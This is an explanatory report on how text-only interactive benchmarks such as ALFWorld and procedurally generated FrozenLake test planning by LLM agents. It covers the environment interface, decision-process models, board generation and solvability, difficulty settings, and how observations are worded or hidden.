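# How text-only interactive benchmarks such as ALFWorld and procedurally generated FrozenLake test planning by LLM agents

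## What a text-only interactive benchmark is

A text-only interactive benchmark tests a language model in a simulated world that the model can see only through written descriptions and change only through written commands. After each command, the model reads what happened and writes the next one. The grade depends on the result of the whole series of commands, whereas an ordinary question-and-answer test grades one reply. An early command can make a later one useless. Researchers use these benchmarks to study planning by LLM agents, which are large language models (LLMs, programs trained to predict text) connected to software that carries out what they write.

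This report uses two of these benchmarks as running examples. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as washing a mug and putting it away. In FrozenLake, it must cross a small grid of ice without stepping into a hole. A program can generate a new board for each attempt.

### The interaction loop

The interface comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make sequences of decisions. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) set out a convention that many benchmarks still follow. A program calls the function `reset`, and the environment (the simulated world) returns a first observation. The agent picks an action, and the program passes it to a second function, `step`, which returns the next observation, a number called the reward, a flag for whether the attempt is over, and some diagnostic information.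 The agent then picks another action. Gym deliberately specified only the environment and not the agent, so a language model can be the agent without any change to the design.

An episode is one attempt at a task. It runs from the first observation until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the step limit, which is the maximum number of actions the program allows. When the agent is a language model, observations and actions are both text. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on both FrozenLake and ALFWorld. The method needs only the two functions, a written description of the environment and a list of legal actions, and the agent never accesses the simulator's internals.

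Episodes can end for different reasons. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the maintained successor to Gym, splits Gym's single end-of-episode flag into two. Termination means that the world has reached a final state, such as the goal or a hole, while truncation means that time ran out and the agent might still have succeeded with more of it. When the agent is a language model, it can also run out of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In the text FrozenLake of *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), an episode also stops when the model has too few tokens left to take in the next observation.

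The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, or over a fixed budget of steps. Both running examples, in their standard forms, have a sparse reward, which is 1 for success at the end and nothing for partial progress. The return of a single episode is therefore 1 or 0, and the average return over many episodes is the success rate.

### Two episodes

The ALFWorld episode below is an invented example. Its wording follows the goal and observation templates in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), with small cuts.

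| Step | Command | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (reset) | You are in the middle of a room. Looking around, you see a cabinet 1, a cabinet 2, a countertop 1, a microwave 1, and a sinkbasin 1. Your task is to: put a clean mug in cabinet. |
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a bread 1, and a knife 1. |
| 2 | go to cabinet 1 | You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed. |
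| 3 | open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. In it, you see a mug 1, and a plate 1. |
| 4 | take mug 1 from cabinet 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the cabinet 1. |
| 5 | go to sinkbasin 1 | You arrive at sinkbasin 1. On the sinkbasin 1, you see a fork 1. |
| 6 | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the mug 1 with the sinkbasin 1. |
| 7 | go to cabinet 1 | You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is open. On it, you see a plate 1. |
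| 8 | put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1 | You put the mug 1 in/on the cabinet 1. (Reward 1, end of episode.) |

The first message lists the receptacles, ALFWorld's term for anything that holds objects, but doesn't indicate where the mug is. The agent reasonably tried the countertop first, then found the mug in a cabinet. The goal is to have a clean mug in a cabinet, and this one wasn't clean, so the agent had to take it away to wash it and then bring it back.

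For FrozenLake, take the default 4×4 board from the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* documentation, with P marking the player, F frozen ice, H a hole and G the goal:

```
P F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The ice is slippery by default, but not in the episode below. S marks the start square once the player has left it.

| Step | Command | Board returned, rows from top to bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
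| 1 | Down | SFFF / PHFH / FFFH / HFFG |
| 2 | Down | SFFF / FHFH / PFFH / HFFG |
| 3 | Right | SFFF / FHFH / FPFH / HFFG |
| 4 | Down | SFFF / FHFH / FFFH / HPFG |
| 5 | Right | SFFF / FHFH / FFFH / HFPG |
| 6 | Right | SFFF / FHFH / FFFH / HFFP (Reward 1, end of episode.) |

The shortest route takes three moves down and three to the right. There are twenty ways to order those six moves, and only three avoid the holes. An agent that alternates right and down falls into a hole on its second move.

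### Decision processes, with and without hidden information

The usual mathematical model of such a world is the Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards.

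The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, which Holt and colleagues use in their planner, reaching the goal on the sixth move is worth about 0.95 and reaching it on the tenth about 0.91. A plain success rate counts both equally.

FrozenLake with the board printed in full fits this model directly. The states are the sixteen squares, the actions are the four directions, and the reward is 1 for entering the goal square and 0 otherwise. Slippery ice changes only T, spreading the probability over several next squares, and the agent still sees exactly where it stands.

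ALFWorld needs the partially observable version, the POMDP. It adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o in place of the state. It therefore has to work from its history h, the record of all its past actions and observations. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, show how to compress that history into a belief state, a probability b(s) = Pr(s | h) for every state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

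b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all the states the world might have been in and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four closed cabinets. Opening one and finding it empty removes that possibility, and each of the other three rises from 1/4 to 1/3. An ideal agent can choose its actions from b alone. A prompted language model usually has the history itself, as the transcript so far in its prompt, and any belief about the mug has to come from reading that transcript correctly.

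### What planning means here

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions for its consequences. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) is stricter: an agent deliberates only if it represents its goal explicitly, predicts the effects of possible courses of action, and applies some criterion to pick the best. An agent that moves down first because that has usually worked would fail this test even if it reached the goal. The main difficulty in inferring planning from a score is that the environment receives only the commands, so it rewards both kinds of agent alike.

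An agent plans offline when it writes the whole plan before acting, and online when it chooses actions as observations come in. In the POMDP literature, as Ross and colleagues describe it, an offline planner works out in advance the best action for every situation that could arise, which can take hours for large problems. An online planner looks only a short way ahead from its current situation. *DESPOT* (2016), a paper on an online planner, describes this approach as interleaving planning with execution. A language model that replies with a single list of moves is offline in a weaker sense, because the list has no alternative moves for unexpected observations.

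A fixed list of moves is enough to solve the board above if the ice is not slippery. By default it is slippery, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3, so all six moves go as planned with probability (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. A fixed list also fails in ALFWorld, because the agent cannot name the cabinet to open before it finds out where the mug is.

The reply format partly determines how much a benchmark tests planning. The FrozenLake prompt in *RAGEN* (2025), a study of training agents by reinforcement learning, warns of slippery ice and allows up to ten moves in one answer. The FrozenLake environment in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* takes one move per turn and returns the updated board each time. Success in the *RAGEN* version can depend much more on looking several moves ahead without feedback.

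### Where the two benchmarks came from

FrozenLake began as a small exercise in OpenAI Gym, whose first release included a group of "toy text" tasks taken from the reinforcement-learning literature. Despite the label, the observation in the version the Farama Foundation now maintains is one integer, the player's position, which runs from 0 at the start to 15 at the goal on the 4×4 board. The observation leaves out the map, so a learning algorithm finds the holes by falling into them over many episodes. Towers and colleagues list FrozenLake beside Blackjack, Taxi and Cliff Walking as problems small enough to solve with a table of values.

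To test language models on FrozenLake, researchers had to convert the game into words and symbols. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this for GPT-4, building on a text conversion from 2023. TextArena, a collection of text games, has its own version, which *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes as Gym's grids moved into a text framework. Later set-ups, such as the one in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generate a new board for each task. This is useful because the default map is in public documentation, so a model may have seen it in training.

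ALFWorld builds on two earlier projects, TextWorld and ALFRED. TextWorld generates text games in the tradition of *Zork* (1980), where the player types commands like "open mailbox" and reads the result. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) built it because commercial games were too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, and a generator let them set the difficulty. ALFRED is a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator called AI2-THOR. Its agents see camera images and have to mark an object's pixels to handle it. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019, conference version 2020) collected 8,055 expert demonstrations for ALFRED, averaging 50 actions each, and their baseline model solved fewer than 5 percent of the tasks.

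ALFWorld combined ALFRED and TextWorld later in 2020. It uses six of ALFRED's task types and describes each scene in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for states, actions, preconditions and effects). TextWorld's engine builds a matching text game from that description. ALFWorld's first agent, BUTLER, learned by imitating an expert over tens of thousands of practice episodes.

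Work on ALFWorld with language models began in 2021, when Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret trained GPT-2, an early model, on its 3,553 training tasks. From 2022, researchers increasingly skipped the training and prompted a model with a few worked examples. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of text-adventure tests, calls ALFWorld's text mode the standard in work on language models. Two agent scaffolds, meaning the prompts, memory and search around a model, are often used for comparison.

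*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model reason between commands by writing free-text thoughts, which don't affect the world but are added to the text the model reads next. On ALFWorld's 134 unseen test games, ReAct solved 57 percent on average over six prompts and 71 percent with the best one, compared with 45 percent for the best prompt without thoughts.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) added a memory between attempts. After a failure, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again. With ReAct choosing the commands, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 rounds of attempts.

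### Why evaluators choose text

When an ALFRED agent fails to put a mug away, it may have misread the image, marked the wrong pixels, bumped into a table or planned badly, and the failure alone does not show which. A text world removes the first three causes. It also shortens the task, because single commands such as "go to", "heat" and "clean" each stand for several physical movements. In the twelve ALFWorld games that Cui and colleagues use, a walkthrough averages about six commands. Yao and colleagues report that some tasks take an expert more than fifty. Much of the difference probably comes from searching, since a walkthrough can go straight to the object. Côté and colleagues saw the abstraction from physical movement as an advantage, because it lets researchers study planning apart from the mechanics of turning a doorknob.

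Text-only benchmarks are also easy to score. ALFWorld's engine stores the state as a set of logical facts (the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed), so a program can check whether the goal is met without a human judge or an image classifier.

A text-only benchmark also runs faster and needs less hardware than a 3D simulator. ALFWorld reports training the same agent at 6.1 episodes per second in text and 0.9 in the simulator, a difference of about seven times. At those rates, its 50,000 training episodes take a little over two hours in text and more than fifteen in the simulator. The text games ran on ordinary processors, while the simulator needed graphics memory to draw each scene. These speeds are for a small network trained from scratch. When the agent is a large language model, as Cui and colleagues point out, the main limit on speed is usually how fast the model produces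 tokens, so a faster environment shortens the evaluation by much less than a factor of seven.

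## Generating worlds and making sure they can be solved

A world used to test an agent must have a solution. If holes cut off the goal on a FrozenLake board, every agent fails, and the board lowers the score without measuring anything about the agent. A person who draws maps by hand can check that each one has a route to the goal. In procedural generation, a program produces boards from random seeds and difficulty settings, so the program has to guarantee a route, and the way it does so affects which boards the agent meets.

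### Drawing boards until one works

Gymnasium's random boards come from a function called `generate_random_map`. Its settings are the size of the board, the probability that a tile is frozen, and a seed, which is a number that makes the draw repeatable. A tutorial, the Farama Foundation's *Frozenlake benchmark*, passes in all three. By default a tile is frozen with probability 0.8. The Farama Foundation guarantees in its documentation that every random board has a path to the goal, and the function keeps that guarantee by rejection sampling:

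1. Draw every tile independently, as ice with probability 0.8 and as a hole otherwise.
2. Put the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right one.
3. Search outward from the start, over ice only, to see whether the goal is reachable.
4. If it isn't, throw the board away and go back to the first step.

Gym's test for this function, reprinted in Qodo's *Validating Environment Implementation Tests in OpenAI Gym*, generates boards 5, 10 and 16 tiles wide and runs its own depth-first search on each. The search follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. The test fails if the search never finds the goal.

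Rejection sampling removes the unsolvable boards without changing the relative odds of the solvable ones. It also takes little compute at the default setting. A shortest route across a 4×4 board crosses five tiles between the start and the goal, and all five are frozen with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. There are 20 such routes, so a random board has between six and seven open shortest routes on average, and most boards pass the first time.

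Suppose an evaluator wants a much more dangerous lake and makes each tile a hole with probability 0.9. A given route is open with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. There are 20 routes, so at most 2 boards in 10,000 have an open one. (The true figure is a little lower, because this sum counts boards with several open routes more than once.) The program would throw away about 5,000 boards or more for each one it kept. A computer can still do that quickly, but the number of discarded boards grows fast with board size. On a 6×6 board, a shortest route needs nine safe tiles and there are 252 routes, so about one board in four million would be kept.

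Requiring a minimum path length also wastes boards. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026), a study of planning from images, uses 16×16 lakes built from sixteen 4×4 blocks, each chosen at random from six designed patterns. The generator places the start and goal at random and discards the board if the shortest path between them is under 25 moves. On an empty 16×16 board, fewer than 1% of random pairs of tiles are that far apart. The researchers found rejection too inefficient for 32×32 boards with a minimum of 50 moves, so they computed the shortest path between every pair of tiles on a board and drew the start and goal from the pairs that qualified.

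### Laying a safe route first

Holt and colleagues built TextFrozenLake, a text version of the game whose main setting is the difficult one, a 4×4 board with hole probability 0.9. Their generator first marks a complete route from start to goal as ice, then turns each remaining cell into a hole with probability 0.9, so every board can be solved and none has to be rejected.

On a 4×4 board the route takes up 7 of the 16 cells, counting the start and the goal. That leaves nine cells, of which about eight become holes on average. All nine do so with probability 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. One board that Holt and colleagues use as a case study is of this kind:

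```
S . H H
H . . H
H H . .
H H H G
```

The dots are ice. The only way across is right, down, right, down, right, down.

This regularity is a drawback of the method. Holt and colleagues describe the generator's choice of route in two ways. In one description, it lays a "Manhattan corridor" or a zig-zag path near the diagonal. In the other, it shuffles three moves right and three moves down, which makes all 20 shortest routes equally likely. The case-study board fits both descriptions. If the zig-zag description is accurate, boards of the same size have the same or nearly the same solution, and an agent could cross many of them by alternating right and down, without knowing where the holes are. This is an inference from the published description, and Holt and colleagues do not report an agent that does it. If the routes are shuffled, an agent that always alternates would still cross about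 8 percent of boards, because its path matches the safe route on one board in twenty and on some others happens to cross only frozen squares.

The difference matters more because the TextFrozenLake agent never sees the map. An agent that crossed the lake on its first attempt might have been lucky or might have picked up the pattern. Running the alternating agent as a baseline would be a simple way to find out. Holt and colleagues include a baseline that moves at random, but that baseline can't reveal this kind of shortcut.

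Under both descriptions, the safe route only goes right or down, so the agent never has to step away from the goal on a board from this generator, however large the board is. Rejection sampling also keeps solvable boards that require such a step.

An agent can also fairly use the guarantee that a path exists, which Holt and colleagues include in the agent's description of the task. If the agent steps down from the start and falls into a hole, it can conclude that the tile to the right of the start must be ice, because otherwise there would be no way out of the corner. This is reasoning about the world, which evaluators should welcome.

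### Slippery ice

The board determines where the holes are, and a separate setting, `is_slippery`, controls what a move does. When it is on, which is the default, the player moves in the intended direction or either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. A move off the edge leaves the player in place. In older versions of the Farama Foundation's documentation, these odds are fixed. The current version has a `success_rate` setting. At 3/4, for example, the player slides to each side with probability 1/8.

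On slippery ice, the best move can be to walk into the edge of the board. On FrozenLake's default 4×4 map, the tile below the start has a hole to its right. A player who moves left from there stays put or slides up or down, and cannot fall in. With unlimited time, a player who always chooses the best move reaches the goal 82 percent of the time (14/17). The remaining risk comes from one tile between two holes, which the player sometimes slides onto. A score of 80 percent would therefore be close to perfect on the slippery version of this map, but on the non-slippery version it would mean that the agent fails one time in five at a puzzle it could solve every time.

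Some language-model versions keep the ice slippery. Like *RAGEN*, *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) warns of it in the prompt, and it also has the model describe the board and predict the result of its moves before answering. The worked example in one of its prompts uses this board, with 0 for a hole and an underscore for ice:

```
_ 0 _ _
0 _ _ _
G _ _ _
_ _ P _
```

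The sample answer is up, left, left, and the predicted board shows the player standing on the goal. With Gymnasium's default odds, those moves reach the goal one time in nine. The example therefore teaches the model to ignore slipping, even though the prompt warns about it. A model that copied the example would do badly unless it saw the board after each move and replanned.

Many other versions turn slipping off. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a teacher model that reads the map as text to help train a model that sees images. The prompt tells the teacher to simulate its planned route and check that it reaches the goal without hitting a hole. This check works only if each move goes in the intended direction. Without slipping, a written route is either right or wrong, and an agent that always gives the same answer needs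 only one attempt per board. With slipping, the evaluator has to average over repeated attempts. Even over 100 episodes, an optimal player's score on the default map would typically vary by about four percentage points between runs.

When the whole map is visible, turning off slipping in FrozenLake also removes a useful test of how the agent responds to unexpected outcomes. The agent can predict every observation, so the task becomes offline planning even when the interface asks for one move at a time.

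### ALFWorld: from a household scene to a text game

ALFWorld has no equivalent of `generate_random_map`. Instead, Shridhar and colleagues converted ALFRED's scenes into text games one by one. The scenes use 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Each room has static receptacles, such as a fridge, and a changing set of portable objects, such as apples and mugs.

The first stage of the conversion writes the scene in PDDL, as a list of facts together with rules for how commands change them. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player standing at a closed microwave that has a mug in it. Below is that state, followed by the command to open the microwave, with its requirements and effects spelled out in the usual PDDL manner:

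```
State:     at(player, microwave)
           in(mug, microwave)
           closed(microwave)
           openable(microwave)

Command:   open microwave
Requires:  at(player, microwave), closed(microwave), openable(microwave)
Removes:   closed(microwave)
Adds:      open(microwave)
```

Any fact that the command doesn't remove stays true, so the mug is still in the microwave afterwards. TextWorld's engine, which runs the finished game, tracks these facts with Fast Downward, a program for solving planning problems written in PDDL. In ALFWorld, Fast Downward maintains the current state and applies the rule for each command, while the agent has to find the plan.

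The last stage turns facts into sentences. A text generator picks a template based on the current state and the latest command, then fills in the names. The `open` command has one template for a receptacle with something in it and another for an empty one. After the command above, the agent would read something like "You open the microwave 1. In it, you see a mug 1." Each task type also has two templates for its goal, and the program uses them equally often, so one game might have "put a clean mug in cabinet" and another "clean some mug and put it in cabinet".

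The six task types leave out ALFRED's tasks that involve slicing food or carrying things in a container such as a bowl. The training games divide up as follows:

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Training games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it in the named place | 790 |
| Examine in Light | Find an object, then turn on a lamp while holding it | 308 |
| Clean & Place | Find an object, wash it at a sink or basin, put it in place | 650 |
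| Heat & Place | Find an object, heat it in a microwave, put it in place | 459 |
| Cool & Place | Find an object, cool it, put it in place | 533 |
| Pick Two & Place | Find two objects of the same kind and put both in place | 813 |

ALFWorld does not need a separate search to check that its tasks can be solved. The tasks come from ALFRED, which includes expert demonstrations of them in a 3D simulator. The text version is more permissive than the simulator, so any task the expert could finish there should also be solvable in text.

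The text world contains only what its facts describe, so it allows some actions that are physically impossible. The facts leave out size, for example, so an agent can put a large pot into a microwave in the text game but not in the simulator. Shridhar and colleagues tested how well their agent BUTLER carried over from the text game to the simulator. On tasks in rooms that were new to it, BUTLER succeeded 35 percent of the time in text and 26 percent in the simulator, even though in the simulator the researchers gave it the true list of visible objects and moved it directly between locations. They attributed part of the drop to physical limits of this kind. A plan that succeeds in ALFWorld's text mode may therefore be impossible for any robot to carry out.

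### How much the worlds vary

A 4×4 FrozenLake board with its start and goal in opposite corners has 14 other tiles, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to arrange ice and holes. An 8×8 board has about 4.6 billion billion possible arrangements. The supply of large boards is practically endless, so an agent that solves new ones can't be relying on memorized answers.

Tiny boards allow few distinct layouts. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses a 3×3 grid with two holes. There are 21 ways to place two holes on the seven free tiles, and two of those block the route, which leaves 19 solvable boards. Over a few hundred training episodes, a model will encounter almost every board many times, even if a program draws each one at random.

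FrozenLake can generate many boards, but the rules are the same on all of them. An agent that knows to avoid holes (H) and reach the goal (G) knows everything that carries over from one board to another. ALFWorld has a fixed list of games, and adding more would require converting more scenes. But each game has its own rooms, objects and goals, and ordinary knowledge helps, such as knowing that a dirty mug might be near a sink.

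CrafterMini, another environment from Holt and colleagues, generates its worlds and also requires a chain of steps that depend on each other. The agent walks around a grid, 5×5 by default, whose edges wrap around so that walking off one side brings it back on the other. Each tile is grass, tree, stone, iron or water. The goal is an iron pickaxe, and the recipes are:

- a wood pickaxe takes 3 wood;
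- a stone pickaxe takes 1 wood and 3 stone;
- an iron pickaxe takes 1 stone pickaxe, which the recipe uses up, and 3 iron.

Collecting from a tile turns it to grass. To make the game solvable, the generator ensures that the grid has at least one tree, one stone tile and one iron tile. This condition looks too weak, because the iron pickaxe takes three units of iron and the published rules don't give the number of units in a tile. If a tile holds one unit, a world with a single iron tile has no solution. If the generator also picks the five tile types equally often, roughly one world in five would have too little stone or iron. The implementation may well handle this in some way that the description leaves out, so anyone reusing the environment should check.

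Each of these environments keeps a single set of rules, but *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules from game to game. It adapts General Video Game AI, an older testbed for game-playing programs, so that a language model can play through text. It has 118 arcade-style games, including versions of Sokoban and Zelda, with up to five levels each. Every game is a short script, written in the Video Game Description Language, that lists the objects, what happens when they touch, and how the game ends. Each level is a small map made of keyboard characters. A translator program turns the script into English for the model. For example, the rule that removes a key when the player's character reaches it becomes "If the avatar touches a key, the key disappears and the avatar obtains it."

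In this benchmark the model has to read the rules each time and can't rely on knowing what an H means. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, won about 10 percent of its games and scored zero on 477 of the 540 levels. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence that unfamiliar rules were hard than of what models can do now. Li and colleagues call the set of games infinite because a new script is quick to write, but the published levels are a fixed list, like ALFWorld's games, until somebody writes more.

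### Difficulty settings

Evaluators usually make FrozenLake harder by enlarging the board or by raising the share of holes. Hole density, the setting that papers most often quote, is a poor measure on its own. Both of these 5×5 boards have eight holes:

```
S F F H H        S F F F F
F F F H H        H H H H F
F F F F F        F F F F F
H H F F F        F H H H H
H H F F G        F F F F G
```

The two boards have the same size and density, but an agent that always tries to get closer to the goal can solve only the left one. The left board takes eight moves, and 36 of its 70 shortest routes are safe, so heading for the goal often works. The right board has only one safe route, which takes 16 moves, including four to the left, away from the goal.

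A 4×4 board with the start and goal in opposite corners cannot contain a trap like the one on the right. A route that doubles back must pass between the same two columns three times, with at least one row between passes, which takes five rows. The same holds with rows and columns swapped. Every solvable 4×4 board of this kind can therefore be crossed in six moves, using only right and down. Such boards are common in work with language models, and a perfect score on them does not establish whether the agent can plan a detour.

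The effect of hole density also depends on how much of the board the agent can see. If the whole map is visible, a hole probability of 0.9 makes the task easy, at least when the generator lays a route first. A 4×4 board then has about one ice tile off the route on average, so the agent only has to follow the ice. A moderate density leaves more dead ends to recognise. A hole probability of 0.9 makes the task very hard when the map is hidden, because almost every wrong step ends the episode.

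The length of the shortest path is a better guide to difficulty, so the minimum of 25 moves in *Thinking with Patterns* is a sensible setting. Length is not enough by itself, though, because a long corridor without side branches can take many moves without requiring any decisions. A fuller description of a set of boards would give the path length, the number of safe shortest routes, and how often the route leads away from the goal. A program can compute all three in a fraction of a second for boards of this size.

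Changing two settings at once makes results harder to interpret. To study larger worlds, Holt and colleagues compare a 4×4 and a 6×6 board at hole probability 0.9 with an 8×8 board at 0.5. Calculating from their generator's rules, the 6×6 board has about 22 holes and only two or three stray ice tiles, while the 8×8 board has about 24 of each. The largest board therefore gives the agent both a longer route and far more places to wander, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

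In ALFWorld, the closest equivalent to a size setting is the number of places where an object might be. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of k closed cabinets, an agent that opens them one by one finds it after (k + 1)/2 openings on average. That is 2.5 openings with four cabinets and 5.5 with ten. Each opening usually takes two commands, one to go to the cabinet and one to open it, so finding the mug among ten cabinets takes about eleven commands on average. Extra objects on an open countertop make the observation longer but barely change the plan. Pick Two & Place is harder than its short goal suggests because the agent may have to search twice.

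## Describing the world in text and hiding part of it

The agent reads only a text description of the world. The designer of that description decides which facts the agent receives, when, and in what form. These choices can make the same board trivial or close to impossible.

### The sentences ALFWorld uses

These are the main templates that Shridhar and colleagues list for ALFWorld's replies, with the slots in parentheses:

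| Command | Situation | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| go to | an open surface | You arrive at (place). On the (receptacle), you see a (object), and a (object). |
| go to | a closed receptacle | You arrive at (place). The (receptacle) is closed. |
| go to | a receptacle the agent opened earlier | You arrive at (place). The (receptacle) is open. On it, you see a (object), and a (object). |
| open | something inside | You open the (receptacle). In it, you see a (object), and a (object). |
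| open | nothing inside | You open the (receptacle). The (receptacle) is empty. |
| take | the object is there | You pick up the (object) from the (receptacle). |
| examine | a clean object | This is a clean (object). |
| any | the command fails or changes nothing | Nothing happens. |

Each reply describes only the place the agent has just reached or the thing it has just handled. The agent sees the objects on a countertop when it arrives, but sees those in a closed cabinet only after opening it. An object's name consists of its type and a number, such as "mug 2". The lists leave out its condition, so a clean mug and a dirty one look the same in the text until the agent examines them.

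The first message of an episode names all the receptacles, so the agent knows from the start everywhere it could look. The text has no distances, so one `go to` command takes the agent to any receptacle from anywhere in the room. The main information missing from the text is where the objects are.

Any command that fails or leaves the world unchanged gets the reply "Nothing happens". A misspelled name, an object that is somewhere else and a closed cabinet door all produce this reply. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four closed cabinets, and the agent tries to take it from cabinet 1 without opening the door. The reply is the same whether or not the mug is inside, so the agent should still give cabinet 1 a probability of 1/4. An agent that concludes the mug isn't there will search only the other three cabinets. One time in four it will fail to find the mug because it misinterpreted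 the reply, even if its search plan was sensible.

Fixed wording also makes the benchmark easier, because the agent never has to handle unfamiliar phrasing. Shridhar and colleagues measured this with BUTLER in the 3D simulator. It completed 19 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 10 percent in new ones when the goals came from templates, but 8 and 3 percent when people wrote the goals in their own words. The human-written goals included 66 verbs and 189 nouns missing from the templates. A large language model has already learned that "chill" means "cool", so its success rate would probably drop less.

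### Keeping the first message in view

Because each reply covers so little, an agent has to remember earlier ones. BUTLER normally reads the episode's first message, followed by up to five of the most recent distinct replies. Shridhar and colleagues tested what the first message contributes by training versions with and without it on all six task types, using eight random seeds. Keeping it helped BUTLER name receptacles correctly in unfamiliar rooms, but it may have been unnecessary in familiar ones. This fits how BUTLER writes commands. It generates them word by word and can copy words from its input, so a list of receptacles gives it the exact names in a kitchen it has never seen.

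A second part of BUTLER's memory, a running summary of the whole episode, helped most in familiar rooms, where keeping track of object locations is useful. A version of BUTLER that acted without feedback completed none of the simulator tasks, so a memorized sequence of commands is not enough to solve them.

A language model agent's prompt usually includes the whole transcript, starting with the first message, but some agent scaffolds cut the older parts. The ReAct and Reflexion agents that Holt and colleagues use for comparison keep only the 51 most recent items of history. If each command and each reply counts as one item, as the description suggests, the first message drops out at the twenty-sixth command. The agent then loses the list of receptacles and the goal, unless another part of the prompt repeats them. An agent that fails late in a long ALFWorld search may therefore no longer have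 the goal in its prompt, but its score would be the same as for any other unsolved task.

### Three ways to show a frozen lake

A FrozenLake designer can show the agent the whole map, and many versions do. RAGEN and the TextArena version print the full grid at the start and again after each reply, with the player's position updated. The latest message contains everything the agent needs, so it doesn't have to remember earlier ones. With slipping turned off, the task is to find a route on a map, which a few lines of code can do perfectly. An agent that fails has either misread the grid or chosen a bad route.

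*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* also prints the full grid on every turn, but in letters that mean nothing by themselves. A is the agent, B the goal, C a hole and D a safe tile. The prompt leaves the rules blank, for the agent to discover through play. The researchers chose abstract letters on purpose, so that a model could not lean on what it had picked up about the game in its earlier training. One of their published episodes starts from this board:

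```
D D D D D D C
D D C D D D D
D D B D D C D
C D D C D D D
D C C C C A C
D D D C D C C
C C D C D D C
```

Three of the four squares around A are holes, so the only safe first move is up. The moves left, up, left and left then lead to the goal. Qwen3-4B, a small model early in its training on the game, moved down and fell into a hole. In its written reasoning, it mistook A for a place it should reach and chose a chain of C squares that seemed to lead there. It also expected to land on squares that are not next to A, so it had lost track of its own position.

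A careful reader could work out part of the code from the drawing. A and B appear once each, so one is probably the player and the other the goal, but the drawing doesn't show which is which. There are 30 Ds and 17 Cs, a weak hint that D is ordinary ground. One safe move would reveal much more, because the letter that moves must be the player and the letter it moves onto must be safe. But an agent that picks its first move at random on this board has only a one-in-four chance of surviving it.

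The letters keep the same meaning on all 20,000 training boards, so a model has to learn the code only once. After a fall, the environment reveals part of the code by stating that the agent moved onto a C and fell into a hole. Once the model knows the code, the display tests the same route finding as an ordinary map. Some of the early improvement in score may therefore come from learning what C stands for, so a researcher who wants to study planning should look at later scores.

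Holt and colleagues hide the entire map in TextFrozenLake. After each move, the agent reads its own coordinates and the kind of tile it is standing on, for example "You are at (0, 1) on ice", where the coordinates are the row and column, counted from zero. The agent also knows the size of the grid, the positions of the start and the goal, the hole density, and that a safe path exists. It finds out that a tile is a hole only by falling in, which ends the episode. This setup tests exploration and, if the agent gets several attempts on the same board, memory. In Holt and colleagues' case study, the agent fell into four different holes before it first reached the goal.

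TextFrozenLake's hidden map would test planning better if the text described the terrain in all four directions around the agent, as it does in CrafterMini, the same researchers' crafting game. If the ice also weren't slippery, an agent could avoid every hole and walk back out of every dead end. Given enough moves, a careful explorer would reach the goal on every solvable board, so any failure would be due to the agent's mistakes.

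### How much luck a hidden board requires

Researchers can use the belief state to calculate how well the best agent could do. On a hidden board, the possibilities in that state are the boards that fit everything the agent has read so far.

In an idealized 4×4 lake, one of the 20 shortest routes between opposite corners is ice, every other tile is a hole, and each route is equally likely to be the safe one. The agent knows all this but sees only its own tile. It starts by assigning each route a probability of 1/20, and each step it survives rules out the routes that don't pass through the tile it has reached. The table tracks an agent that alternates right and down.

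| Move | Tile reached | Routes still possible | Chance of surviving this move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | (0, 0) | 20 | |
| Right | (0, 1) | 10 | 10/20 |
| Down | (1, 1) | 6 | 6/10 |
| Right | (1, 2) | 3 | 3/6 |
| Down | (2, 2) | 2 | 2/3 |
| Right | (2, 3) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Down | (3, 3), the goal | 1 | 1 |

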